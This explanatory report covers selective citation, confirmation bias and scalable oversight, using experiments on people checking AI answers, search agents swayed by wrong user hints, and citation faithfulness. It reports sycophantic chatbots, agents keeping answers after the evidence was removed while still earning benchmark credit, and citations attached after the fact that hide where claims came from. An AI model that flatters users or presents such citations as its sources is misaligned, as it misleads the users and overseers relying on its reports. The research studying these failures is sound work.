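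Reports also tend to cite only a few sources, so readers can't assume that a writer with more support would have shown it. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) tested this situation with 414 students. A sender saw lettered balls from an urn that was either red or yellow and could show a receiver only one or three of them. The receiver estimated the probability that the urn was red, and the sender earned more when the estimate was higher. Balls marked A made up 45 per cent of those in the red urn and 10 per cent of those in the yellow one.

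When the sender had only one ball and it was an A, receivers put the probability at 82 per cent on average, the correct answer. When the sender could pick one ball out of 50, receivers put it at 64 per cent. But 50 balls from either urn will almost always include an A, so if every sender had shown their best ball, the correct answer would have been about 50 per cent. Some senders were reluctant to mislead, which made an A slightly more informative than that, but receivers' guesses were still about 10 points too high on average.

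These receivers knew how many balls the sender had and got feedback after every round. Most readers of reports have neither advantage. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a simpler disclosure experiment in which, without repeated feedback, many people were not sceptical enough about what others had left out.

Hearing from both sides is a natural remedy. Milgrom and Roberts found that the decision maker needs less knowledge and sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. But giving each side equal space can mislead. In an example from Cao and Sun's *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026), a fifth of all observations equal 9 and the rest equal 4, so the true average is 5. If one side presents only 9s and the other presents an equal number of 4s, a reader who averages them gets 6.5.

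Cao and Sun solve this by giving each study a fixed weight before anyone knows the results, and leaving its slot empty if its owner withholds it. Each study can fill only its own slot, so reposting a result doesn't add to its weight. The rare 9s then get only their proper weight, and the average is 5. In the model from *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026), adding an opponent can also leave the decision maker worse off when presenting evidence takes resources. Each side then discloses less if it expects the other to disclose more.

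### What a report must disclose

The reader of a report learns that a writer who followed some procedure chose to cite these documents. To calculate a likelihood ratio, the reader therefore has to know enough about the procedure to estimate how probable the same report would have been if its claim were false.

In the worked example, a complete record needs only the number of documents the writer read (*n*) and the number that supported the claim (*k*). The ratio is then 3ᵏ/2ⁿ⁻ᵏ. If the writer cites two supporting documents without reporting *n*, the ratio could be anything from 9 to 1 in favour of the claim (*n* = 2) to 29,000 to 1 against it (*n* = 20). A writer who didn't keep count can still state the search terms, roughly how many documents were available and the rule for stopping. The reader could then estimate a ratio of something like 1.07 instead of 9, but still couldn't tell what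 the unreported documents contained.

The 3 and the ½ also depend on the writer's standard for deciding that a document supported the claim. The writer should state that standard in the report, list the documents that failed it so that someone else can reclassify a few, and say which documents share an origin. Gao's result implies that the record must be hard to trim, for example because the search tool saves it automatically.

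If the record is complete, the sources are independent and the writer judges them all by the same standard, the ratio is the same whether the writer drafted the conclusion before or after the search. But a draft can influence which search terms the writer tries and how generously they read the results, so they should state in the report when they drafted the conclusion.

Requiring a minimum number of references would do little. Farina and colleagues likewise argue that rules forcing senders to show a fixed number of items have little effect, because senders with plenty to choose from already show that many. The county memo, with its four studies, would have met such a requirement. If the analyst had read nine studies to find those four, the ratio would be about 2.5 instead of 81 under the probabilities used here, and the head of department could have asked to see the other five.

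## What happens when people check an answer they have already seen?

The head of department in the county memo checked the references only after reading the sentence they were meant to support. With more time, the department head could also have questioned the model about its draft or searched the web for the effects of home visits. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of check in *Confirmation bias: A challenge for scalable oversight*. Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

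### Questioning the model

In the chat experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a probability for each option, discussed the question with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, then gave new probabilities. They typically spent about seven minutes on each question and could not consult anything else. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's direct answer was right for exactly three of each person's four, but told participants only that the model was right most of the time.

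People got 55 per cent of the questions right on their own and 71 per cent after talking with the model. But the model alone scored 75 per cent, so they would have scored higher by accepting all its answers.

Each person faced exactly one wrong answer, which makes it possible to work out where the four points went. In 72 of those 192 cases (37.5 per cent) the person ended up with the right answer anyway. For the total to come to 71 per cent, people must have been right on about 82 per cent of the questions that the model got right, and so have spoiled the other 18 per cent. In general, suppose a model is right with probability *m*, and a checker corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *s* of its right ones. Then checking changes accuracy by

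*c*(1 − *m*) − *sm*

which here is 0.375 × 0.25 − 0.18 × 0.75, or about −0.04.

Even the 37.5 per cent overstates how often questioning exposed a wrong answer. When Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations, they found that in 20 of them the model had given the right answer this time. Another 12 involved slips, prior knowledge, an outside source or no useful information. In the remaining 40, people caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from its replies, so questioning exposed about one wrong answer in five.

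The conversations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but they also made people more confident in wrong answers. On average, the odds people gave to the model's answer rose by a factor of about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong.

Half of the participants had first read two arguments written by the model, one for each option, and this made them less deferential. The odds they gave to the model's answer rose by a factor of 2.9, compared with 5.0 for the other participants. They were also right more often when the model was wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison. Their overall accuracy was 73 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

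People who saw both arguments also gave less well calibrated probabilities. Their Brier score, which measures the squared gap between stated probabilities and the truth, was 0.376, compared with 0.329 for those who didn't (lower is better). Recchia and colleagues explain that the model was usually right, so people who trusted it more scored well. The result might not hold with a less reliable model.

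### Twenty minutes of web research

Seven minutes with a chatbot allows little checking, so the researchers ran a more demanding experiment. They paid 106 freelancers $17.50 per question to research 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave a second estimate. Participants then searched the web for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. GPT-4 was again right 75 per cent of the time. Half of the participants also received six research questions, written by GPT-4 and meant to help them find out whether its answer was wrong.

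The guidance didn't help. People who received it scored 73 per cent, against 74 for those who didn't. In the first wave of 67 people, the guided group did slightly worse. The gap disappeared in a second wave of 39, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer, but that wave was too small to rule out a modest effect. The guidance was also mediocre. For the twelve questions that the model got wrong, experts thought only about 40 per cent of the suggestions would steer a non-expert towards the truth.

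People became more confident in the model's answers after doing their research, even when those answers were wrong and even when they could earn the bonus. The paper plots these ratings without listing them, but they can be roughly reconstructed from its reported averages. Among people without guidance, the odds given to the *correct* option rose by a factor of about 3.2 between the first estimate and the last. The odds given to the *model's* option rose about twice as much when it was right as when it was wrong. Since the model gave three right answers for every wrong one, these figures imply that the odds given to its option rose about sevenfold when it was right and three-and-a-half-fold when it was wrong.

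Someone who began undecided would thus have finished about 88 per cent sure of a right answer and 78 per cent sure of a wrong one. Part of that rise came from reading the answer, before any research. Someone who knew how often the model was right and did no research would have been 75 per cent sure of every answer. After twenty minutes of searching, people were therefore slightly surer of a typical wrong answer than the model's record would justify.

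Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI answer, and they averaged 73 per cent. The researchers had not assigned them at random, and their scores ranged from 50 to 90 per cent, so the average is not very reliable. But the two best of the ten beat all 106 people who had seen the model's answers.

Both models date from 2023, and current ones would make fewer mistakes on questions like these, which makes it harder for checking to improve accuracy. If a model is right 95 per cent of the time and a checker fixes half of its errors, accuracy still falls if the checker spoils more than 2.6 per cent of the correct answers. People would probably spoil fewer answers from a better model, but they might also catch fewer errors. Most of the errors caught in the chat experiment involved contradictions or gaps that careful questioning could expose, and a more capable model may be wrong without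 contradicting itself.

### Searching the web for a false claim

People who look up a suspicious news story are in much the same position as the freelancers. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments in which Americans judged popular news articles, most only days old, and professional fact-checkers rated the same articles. Asking people to search online raised the share who rated a false or misleading article as true by 5.7 to 10.7 percentage points.

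In one experiment, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. Of those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6 per cent changed their answer to true. Only 5.8 per cent of those who had wrongly believed it changed their answer to false. The researchers repeated this with new people three to six months after the articles came out, when fact-checks had time to appear, and searching still raised belief by 6.6 points.

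Searching often raised belief in true articles as well as false ones. In the two experiments that compared separate groups of people, searching raised belief by 7.2 and 15 points for true articles and by 5.7 and 10.7 points for false ones. People seem to have taken similar coverage as a reason to believe a story, although it was often available for false stories too.

The search terms help to explain this. In the last experiment, a browser extension recorded what people typed and what Google returned. About 9 per cent of the searches on false articles copied the headline or web address. Of those, 77 per cent brought up at least one unreliable news site in the top ten results, compared with 21 per cent of other searches. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". None of the searches containing "famine" without "engineered" returned an unreliable site, but 63 per cent of searches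 for "engineered famine" did.

Belief in false articles did not rise among people who saw only very reliable search results. But Aslett and colleagues did not assign the results at random, so people who saw reliable ones may have been more careful in other ways.

The analyst took the wording of the search "home visits reduce hospital admissions" from the draft in the same way. With medical studies, the danger is that the results will be accurate but one-sided, rather than junk news.

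Other studies found that searching helps. *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?* (2021) reports that online search reduced false beliefs on average, regardless of the searchers' goals. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* (2023), 104 people rated the credibility of misleading videos at 2.2 on average before searching the internet and 1.9 afterwards. They were sceptical to begin with, so they may have searched differently from people who half believed what they had seen. The effect of searching probably also depends on whether reliable corrections are easy to find.

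Searching more is not a dependable fix. Leung and Urminsky, who studied slanted search terms, asked half of 130 people to do a second search about caffeine and health. Their final beliefs were tied to their original ones at least as closely as those of people who searched once. Prompting people to consider how the opposite search term might have changed their beliefs worked better. The researchers assigned other people to search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, which normally left the two groups 1.67 points apart on a seven-point scale. The gap shrank to 0.87 when people answered this prompt first.

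Changing the results was more promising. In one study, Leung and Urminsky showed 251 people the same balanced results under different search terms, and their beliefs did not differ. So the terms had affected beliefs through the results they retrieved, and people were willing to take in a broader set of results. In another, 793 people asked a chatbot about age and mental ability. Those whose chatbot was instructed to cover several perspectives ended up with more positive views than those whose chatbot gave the most relevant answer, and they found their chatbot just as useful. Neither study measured whether beliefs became more accurate.

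### Do agreeable chatbots make it worse?

In their number puzzle, Batista and Griffiths also tested chatbots that were told which kind of examples to pick. When the chatbot was told to pick examples that fitted the person's guess, 8.4 per cent of people found the rule, statistically equivalent to the result with an ordinary chatbot. When it was told to pick examples that contradicted the guess, 14.1 per cent found the rule, about half the share who did so with random examples. Random examples were apparently more useful than those chosen to contradict the guess.

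In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found much less cause for worry. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and how to estimate a tax bill. People said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or first talked to a chatbot running GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic. It tended to flatter people and take their side, and it raised 63 per cent more arguments for a person's leaning than against it.

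Yet the conversations with the chatbot pulled people away from their initial leanings, shrinking the gap between people leaning in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations. On tasks with a correct answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations and confidence by 0.14. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82 per cent had expected the gap to widen. An even more sycophantic version of the chatbot weakened the benefit but did not leave people more polarised than those who decided alone.

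The two experiments differ in ways that help reconcile their results. In the number puzzle, the chatbot's examples were the only new information, so choosing them to fit the guess left people with almost nothing to learn from. A chatbot discussing a tax bill can flatter someone and still explain how tax bands work. The comparisons also differ. Batista and Griffiths compared chatbots only with one another, so their results can't show that an ordinary chatbot is worse than none. Conlon and Schwardmann included a group that worked without a chatbot. Their finding also fits the chat experiment by Recchia and colleagues, where talking to the model took people from 55 to 71 per cent.

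But the conclusion in the county memo came from the model, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann studied what happens to the user's own leaning. Someone who drops a sensible idea because a chatbot talked them out of it would count as less polarised in their experiment. Their results are good evidence against the fear that chatbots mostly harden people's existing views, but much weaker evidence on whether people notice when the chatbot is wrong.

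People often change their answer when an AI system contradicts them. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues asked 81 people to choose a diagnosis for a described patient, then played them a scripted AI recommendation. People changed their diagnosis 45.7 per cent of the time when the recommendation disagreed and 1.2 per cent when it agreed. Agreement raised their confidence, while disagreement barely changed it on average. The script determined whether the AI agreed, so agreement carried no information about the patient. The study did not score any diagnosis as correct, so it can't show whether the changes were improvements.

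### How can confidence rise when accuracy doesn't?

This can happen even to the flawless reasoner in Batista and Griffiths's explanation. Suppose a rule is equally likely to be A or B, and a certain kind of example turns up 80 per cent of the time under A and 20 per cent under B. Half of a large group guess A and half guess B, and a chatbot gives each person an example generated from their own guess.

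Someone who guessed A sees an A-like example 80 per cent of the time and becomes 80 per cent confident in A. The rest of the time they see a B-like example, and their confidence in A drops to 20 per cent. On average, confidence in the original guess rises from 50 to 68 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The same is true of people who guessed B. Equal numbers switch in each direction, so half of the group is still wrong. With more rounds built on the same guess, each person's confidence approaches certainty.

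A checker can get a similar result without any chatbot by testing the wrong parts of an answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that their freelancers became more confident whenever they found support for *any* of the model's claims. One question asked which of two Lojban sentences better translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." Both sentences begin with the same four words. GPT-4's answer explained that these mean "At the funeral, I" and included verifying this among its research suggestions. A freelancer who did so would have confirmed a claim in the answer, but because the words appear in both options, this would not favor either one (the likelihood ratio is 1). The sentences differ only in their verbs, *klaku* and *krixa*, so looking those up could settle the question.

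Most side claims are a little more informative than that. Suppose an answer makes five of them, and each independently checks out 90 per cent of the time if the answer is right and 80 per cent if it is wrong. Confirming all five gives a likelihood ratio of (0.9/0.8)⁵, or about 1.8, which should raise someone's confidence in the answer from 75 to 84 per cent. If they feel that each confirmation doubles the odds, they will reach 99 per cent. Extra time makes this worse if they spend it confirming more side claims.

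### When does checking work?

It helps if the checker has knowledge that the model lacks. In an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people working with a chatbot did better than either the chatbot or people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people sent fewer messages in conversations that ended in a right answer (4.5 on average, against 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one). They suggest that people often answered from their own knowledge where they could and deferred to the model where they couldn't. Some conversations may also have been longer because the questions were harder. If Recchia and colleagues' explanation is right, this advantage will shrink as models' knowledge grows. It should last longest for information a model can't access, such as whether the county's hospitals had changed their admission rules.

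A check is also more useful if it rarely leads people to reject a correct answer. For example, when people open every reference to see whether it exists, *s* in the formula is close to zero. Nearly every error caught is therefore a gain, although this check catches only one kind of error.

To catch the memo's actual mistake, the head of department needed a check that would come out differently if the conclusion was false, with search terms that didn't come from the draft. Having a model do the search doesn't help if it also looks for evidence that supports the draft. Some designs withhold the model's answer until the person has made a judgement, but someone who has already read the answer can still write down what they would expect to see if it were wrong. Searching for "heart failure admissions by county" would have been better than searching for "home visits reduce hospital admissions",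 and would probably have taken less time than opening the references.

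## Does a model search fairly once it has been given a hypothesis?

The head of department could give the whole check to a model, which has no career at stake in the health department and can read more in ten minutes than a person can in an afternoon. But whoever asks it to check the memo will probably paste in the memo's conclusion. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, measured how a wrong answer in the request affects a model's search and its final answer.

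The test used 200 small invented worlds so that models could not answer from memory. Each world had about two dozen very short documents about fictional people. One question asked who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Three first-hand records from the time named the right author, Dagny Vantiel. Three later documents named Maren Corvane, and the rest were irrelevant. The model had a search tool that returned up to three titles with short previews, and a reader that opened one document in full. It could use these tools up to eight times in total before answering.

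Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with a wrong hint. In the example, the user said they believed the answer was Maren Corvane but weren't sure, and asked the model to check. The experiment included ten models, but Anthropic's Fable 5 returned too many empty responses for a fair comparison. In the table, "counter-evidence" means a document that names the right author, and the arrows show the change from trials without a hint to trials with the wrong hint.

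| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Search returned counter-evidence | Model opened counter-evidence | Gave the wrong name after opening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76% → 21% | 76% → 21% | 19% → 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 76% → 35% | 76% → 33% | 1% → 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 76% → 66% | 58% → 26% | 2% → 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 76% → 75% | 75% → 68% | 23% → 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 76% → 75% | 76% → 74% | 1% → 25% |
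| Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75% → 75% | 75% → 74% | 5% → 18% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | none detected | 76% → 76% | 74% → 75% | 0% → 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | none detected | 80% → 81% | 77% → 78% | 1% → 1% |
| Opus 5 | none detected | 77% → 79% | 77% → 77% | 0% → 0% |

So a model can search fairly after a wrong hint, but most of these models didn't. General ability doesn't explain the difference very well, since Sol, the more capable of OpenAI's two GPT-5.6 models, lost almost as much accuracy as Luna.

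### Three ways to miss counter-evidence

The GPT-5.6 models mostly failed to retrieve the counter-evidence. Luna put the wrong author's name into 79 per cent of its queries after the hint, and 14 per cent without it. Because the search tool matched keywords, these queries tended to return documents about that author. People who searched for "engineered famine" got unreliable news sites in much the same way. When Luna did open counter-evidence, it usually got the answer right.

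Xiao and Yu say they can't tell whether Luna was looking for support or just reusing the user's words. A search engine that matches meaning rather than exact words might have returned a broader set of documents for the same queries.

With the hint, Qwen3-Next usually retrieved the counter-evidence but did not open it. When its results included a document naming the right author, it opened one 39 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent without the hint.

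Models can fail to use a good source even without a hint. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) gave two models difficult questions and a library of about 100,000 documents. The researchers placed a page containing the answer at the top of the first results, but the models opened a decisive source in only 36 to 46 per cent of trials. A wrong hint made no consistent difference. In an example from *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), an agent retrieved a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the right one, then guessed without consulting the list.

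GLM-5, MiniMax and Haiku opened the counter-evidence but still gave the wrong name more often. With three documents on each side, a reader who only counted them would find a tie, which the user's hint might then break. To get the answer right, a model had to give first-hand records more weight than later ones.

Agents can also keep an answer after the evidence for it is gone. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers removed the evidence for the correct answer from biological data. Agents built on Claude noticed the loss but often didn't act on it, and they still received 77 per cent of the benchmark's credit. They often kept the same answer even when researchers reversed the evidence. Most runs that kept the answer never mentioned a conflict between the data and known biology, which might have been a reasonable ground for distrusting the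 data.

Someone supervising such a search could detect the first two failures from a log of opened documents, but not the third, because MiniMax's log would look almost as balanced with the wrong hint as without it.

### The order of the results

In a separate set of worlds, Xiao and Yu gave the model no hint and changed only the order of the first page of results. The page always contained one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one irrelevant document. The model had three tool calls, enough to search once and open both relevant documents.

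Models gave the wrong answer more often when the wrong document came first. The increase ranged from 7.6 percentage points for GLM-5 to 66 for MiniMax. The effect was clear in nine of the ten models, and the tenth, Fable 5, again had too many missing responses to tell. GLM-5's increase was small partly because it declined to choose an answer in 89 per cent of trials.

Opus 5 had not been swayed by the user's wrong hint, but the order of the results shifted its answers by 26 points. When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 opened the right one in 58 trials and never gave the wrong answer in those. It gave the wrong answer in 43 per cent of the other 142 trials. It weighed the two documents well when it read both, but it often stopped after the first.

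When the researchers instead put the full text of all the relevant documents into the prompt, order made no detectable difference for nine of the ten models. The comparison isn't perfect, since the models also didn't have to use tool calls for reading. Still, the result is a reason to give a model the full text of a small set of sources where that's practical, so that it can't leave any unopened.

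### When the hypothesis is the model's own

Wrong hints may lower accuracy more because models treat the user as a reliable source than because of confirmation bias. Xiao and Yu acknowledge this possibility and also suggest sycophancy. Correct hints raised accuracy by 2 to 30.5 points, as one would expect if models gave weight to what users told them. Luna's accuracy rose 30.5 points with correct hints and fell 43.5 with wrong ones, so hints would improve its average accuracy only if more than about 59 per cent of them were right. But a user who asks for a check mainly needs help when the hint is wrong.

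The model that wrote the county memo had reached its conclusion itself rather than taking it from a user. In the closest condition in Xiao and Yu's experiment, the model was asked to state an initial hypothesis in one sentence before it searched. This had smaller and less consistent effects than a user's hint. Changes in accuracy ranged from −6.0 to +9.5 points, and only GLM-5's 9.5-point gain met the researchers' standard for detection.

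That is encouraging, but it may not apply to the memo. Xiao and Yu had invented all the names, so a model was very unlikely to guess "Maren Corvane" before searching. Its hypothesis was probably vague, or it named someone no document supported as the answer. But the memo's claim that home visits cut admissions is specific and plausible, and a search will find real studies that seem to support it.

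Pagadala and colleagues tested more realistic mistakes. They asked four open-weight models to answer hard questions from memory and kept the wrong answers. They then put each wrong answer back into the conversation as something the model had already stated, and supplied passages containing the right answer. Qwen3.5, Gemma and gpt-oss reached 93 to 95 per cent accuracy, within about two points of their accuracy without the earlier answer. Nemotron's accuracy fell from 73 per cent to 57.

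Most of these models could therefore correct themselves when a passage contained the right answer. They did much worse when the passage was on topic but didn't contain the answer. Gemma declined to answer 383 such questions when its earlier answer was left out of the conversation. When the researchers put that answer back, stated confidently, Gemma repeated it on 160 of them. The memo's analyst is in a similar position, because studies of home visits elsewhere are relevant but can't settle what caused the fall in this county. If the model checking the draft hadn't written it, it might have answered that the evidence doesn't settle the question.

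It isn't clear that models treat their own claims more critically than a user's. Pagadala and colleagues gave two search agents the same tentative wrong answer in the same words, presented as coming from either the user or the model. The apparent source made no difference on average, though it affected the two models in opposite ways. The models did worse when a user claimed to be certain and asked for confirmation. Nemotron then lost 33 points even with the right answer in the supplied passages. gpt-oss lost 13 points, more often because it declined to answer than because it agreed with the user.

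Earlier searches can also keep a model on the wrong track. Xiao and Yu gave models a record of ten search steps, then measured how often they found the line of inquiry that led to the answer. Qwen3-Next found it in 87 per cent of trials after ten steps on neutral material, but in only 23.5 per cent after ten steps towards a dead end. Seven other models showed smaller drops, of 4 to 17 percentage points. Describing the same steps as another assistant's work made no detectable difference. Asking a model to imagine that someone else wrote the draft may therefore help less than starting a new conversation without it.

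Models also generate hypotheses during ordinary searches. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) traced the key information in agents' queries and found that more than half of the queries drew on something that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a retrieved document. When a search returned evidence for the correct answer, the agents used it within the next three steps less than a third of the time.

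Another of the paper's results may count against the idea that agents cling to their guesses. When the researchers removed every document that supported the right answer, agents answered 6 per cent of questions correctly on average, compared with 26 per cent when they had no search tool. The researchers see this as a sign that agents search mainly for confirmation, but many agents had evidently given up a correct answer when they couldn't find support for it.

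### Do models choose tests that could prove them wrong?

In Wason's number task, people often tested only examples that fitted their guess. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on a version of this task. Each game began with three numbers that satisfied a hidden rule, such as "all odd" or "at least one multiple of 3". The model then stated a guess, proposed three more numbers and learned whether they fitted the rule. It repeated this 45 times. The starting numbers always fitted at least three other plausible rules, so the first guess was often wrong.

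With no special instructions, 58 to 88 per cent of a model's tests fitted its current guess, depending on the model. The models found the rule in 6 to 73 per cent of games, with Gemini 2.5 Pro doing best. By the same measure, 36 per cent of tests fitted the current guess among Wason's students who got the rule right first time, and 81 per cent among those who didn't.

Models that made fewer confirming tests tended to find more rules, but this doesn't explain all of the differences. When Qwen3-32B wrote out its reasoning first, its success rate rose from 33 to 41 per cent of games, but its share of confirming tests also rose, from 67 to 88 per cent. The extra reasoning evidently helped in some other way.

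A confirming test can still be useful because it can expose a guess that is too broad, as Klayman and Ha showed. In *FALSIFYBENCH*, Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) criticise Jhaveri's study for not taking this into account. They designed their own games so that the first guess would usually be too narrow. For example, the player might see a bat, a bird and a tarsier when the hidden category is all animals. Someone who guesses "vertebrates" must test a non-vertebrate, such as an insect, to discover the mistake.

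Some newer models did well. Only 27 per cent of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were confirming, and it found the category in 75 per cent of games. For models without built-in reasoning, 66 to 82 per cent of tests were confirming, and they found the category in 33 to 41 per cent of games. The smallest models did poorly even with reasoning, and GPT-5-Nano found the category in only 12 per cent of games.

In these games, the player learns after each test whether the example fits. A search for studies provides no such feedback, so a model that chooses good tests in a game might still struggle to judge conflicting sources.

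### Which remedies worked?

Xiao and Yu tried two instructions on six of their models, with the wrong hint left in place each time. The first was to search explicitly for evidence against the model's leading hypothesis before answering. The second was to open at least one source supporting each candidate answer the model had seen.

| Model | Effect of the wrong hint (points) | Change with "seek evidence against" | Change with "read both sides" |
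|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −42.0 | +40.0 | +21.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −43.5 | +30.0 | +16.5 |
| GLM-5 | −21.2 | +30.1 | +11.2 |
| Qwen3-Next | −34.0 | +23.0 | +1.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | none detected | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −21.5 | −10.5 | −12.5 |

Telling models to seek evidence against their hypothesis recovered nearly all of Sol's loss and most of Luna's and Qwen3-Next's. GLM-5 gained more than it had lost from the hint, although it opened counter-evidence barely more often. The instruction may have changed how GLM-5 weighed what it read.

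With the instruction, MiniMax opened counter-evidence 7 points more often but became 10.5 points less accurate. Xiao and Yu don't establish why. The model had already been opening such documents in most trials, so its main difficulty was judging them, and more reading didn't fix that. Anyone who measured the instruction's success by how many opposing sources the model opened would have recorded an improvement.

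The instruction "Read both sides" covers only candidates that the model has already seen. If a search has turned up only Maren Corvane, the model can comply by opening one document about her. In the memo's case, a model could read studies for and against home visits without finding the day clinics.

Jhaveri and colleagues borrowed two remedies from research on people. For "think in opposites", they told the model to pick a feature of an example and try numbers with the opposite feature. For the "dual goal", they replaced "yes" and "no" with two invented labels, DAX and MED, and asked the model to discover the rule for each, so a test outside the main rule was no longer a failure. Among the six models that reasoned before answering, average success rose from 42 per cent to 55 per cent with "think in opposites" and 57 per cent with the dual goal. Among the five that answered directly, it rose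 from 19 per cent to 25 per cent with "think in opposites" but fell to 13 per cent with the dual goal.

The researchers also trained two Qwen3 models on tests produced under the "think in opposites" instruction, so that they would search this way without being told to. Both improved at the number game and at a puzzle about which objects switch on a machine. The smaller model also became better at correcting its mathematics. With up to five retries, it solved 60 per cent of the problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, up from 33 per cent. The larger model's gains in mathematics were small enough to be due to chance. In both cases, the researchers told the model whenever its answer was wrong.

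Another approach is to search from several hypotheses at once. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Before Committing*, had a model propose up to five possible directions, search each one separately, and compare the evidence before answering. On one set of hard web questions, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-122B from 46.7 to 60.0 per cent. But running the ordinary search five times and keeping the most confident answer achieved 58.3 per cent, so most of the gain may have come from several independent attempts. Their method needed fewer searches and page visits than five full runs.

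The simplest remedy is to leave out the hint, since Xiao and Yu measured every loss in their first experiment against the same model answering the same question without one. The head of department could open a new conversation and ask how heart failure admissions had changed in each county and what might explain the changes, without mentioning the memo. The search could still miss something important. Even without a hint, most of the models in that experiment retrieved no document naming the right author in about a quarter of trials, although each collection held fewer than 30 documents.

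## Do citations added after drafting show where a claim came from?

The analyst found the memo's references by hand, but software can do the same job. In post-hoc citation, a system looks for sources to attach to existing text. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system that does this with Google's language model PaLM. Current models would perform each step better, but the steps are still a good guide to what such a system can and can't correct.

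### How RARR attaches sources to a draft

In one example from the RARR paper, a draft states that a sleeping person's nose switches between nostrils about every 45 minutes. RARR processes this claim in five steps.

1. PaLM splits the draft into points to check by writing questions that cover its claims, such as "How often do your nostrils switch?" It does this three times, and RARR pools the questions.
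2. RARR searches Google for each question, takes five web pages, cuts them into passages of four sentences and keeps the most relevant passage.
3. PaLM works out how the draft and the passage would each answer the question. Here the passage reports a study that found a switch about every two hours, so they disagree.
4. PaLM changes as little of the draft as it can, replacing "45 minutes" with "2 hours". Where the draft and the passage agree, it changes nothing.
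5. RARR picks up to five passages that together cover the questions best, and attaches them to the revised draft.

RARR is a better procedure than the analyst's because it can reveal that the draft is wrong. When Gao and colleagues ran it on answers to factual questions, their accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points.

But RARR is also designed to preserve the draft. The researchers scored it partly on how much of the original text survived, and it rejected any edit longer than 50 characters or half the text. It therefore couldn't satisfactorily repair a draft that rested on a false premise. It also tended to keep claims it had found no support for. Human raters judged that sources fully supported 35 per cent of the sentences in the factual answers before RARR's edits and 43 per cent afterwards.

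RARR also sometimes corrected a fact but not the conclusion based on it. In one draft, Homer Simpson has five fingers and so needs only one hand to count to five. RARR corrected the number to four on each hand but left the conclusion unchanged. A similar system might correct a wrong percentage in the county memo but leave the word "cut".

The researchers also tried using the draft's own sentences as search queries. One draft claimed that California produces the most peaches, and searching for that sentence returned an article that supported it. RARR's usual method generated the question "Which state produces the most peaches?", which led to a newer article reporting that South Carolina had overtaken California. RARR's overall score was lower with the better search, because correcting the sentence meant changing more of the draft.

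The measure of support had a related weakness. During development, the researchers estimated it with this formula:

support score = average over sentences *s* of [ max over passages *e* of P(*e* supports *s*) ]

Because the score is the maximum across passages, one supporting passage is enough. If one passage has a 0.95 probability of supporting the sentence and four others contradict it, the sentence still scores 0.95, as it would if all five agreed. Gao and colleagues call this definition "permissive" and acknowledge that some uses would need a stricter one, under which no source may contradict the claim.

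### Correct citations and faithful citations

In generation-time citation, a model produces the text and its citations in the same pass, usually from documents that a search has already retrieved. One might expect these citations to show where each claim came from. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, explain why they may not. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model retrieved documents to write from.)

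Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Germany and gives it two documents. The first states that the capital is Berlin, and the second that Berlin has the best nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the first document. The answer has citation correctness because the document supports it, but it has citation faithfulness only if the model derived it from the document. The model probably learned the answer in training, so it may have produced "Berlin" from memory and then picked a document that matched, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. The reader can't tell which happened, because the sentence and citation are the same either way.

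They define a citation as faithful if the model retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. They therefore describe post-hoc citations as unfaithful by design. That seems too broad for a system that also revises the draft. RARR's "2 hours" came from the study it found, while the claims it left unchanged came from PaLM. A reader would need the record of edits to tell which claims came from the study and which from PaLM.

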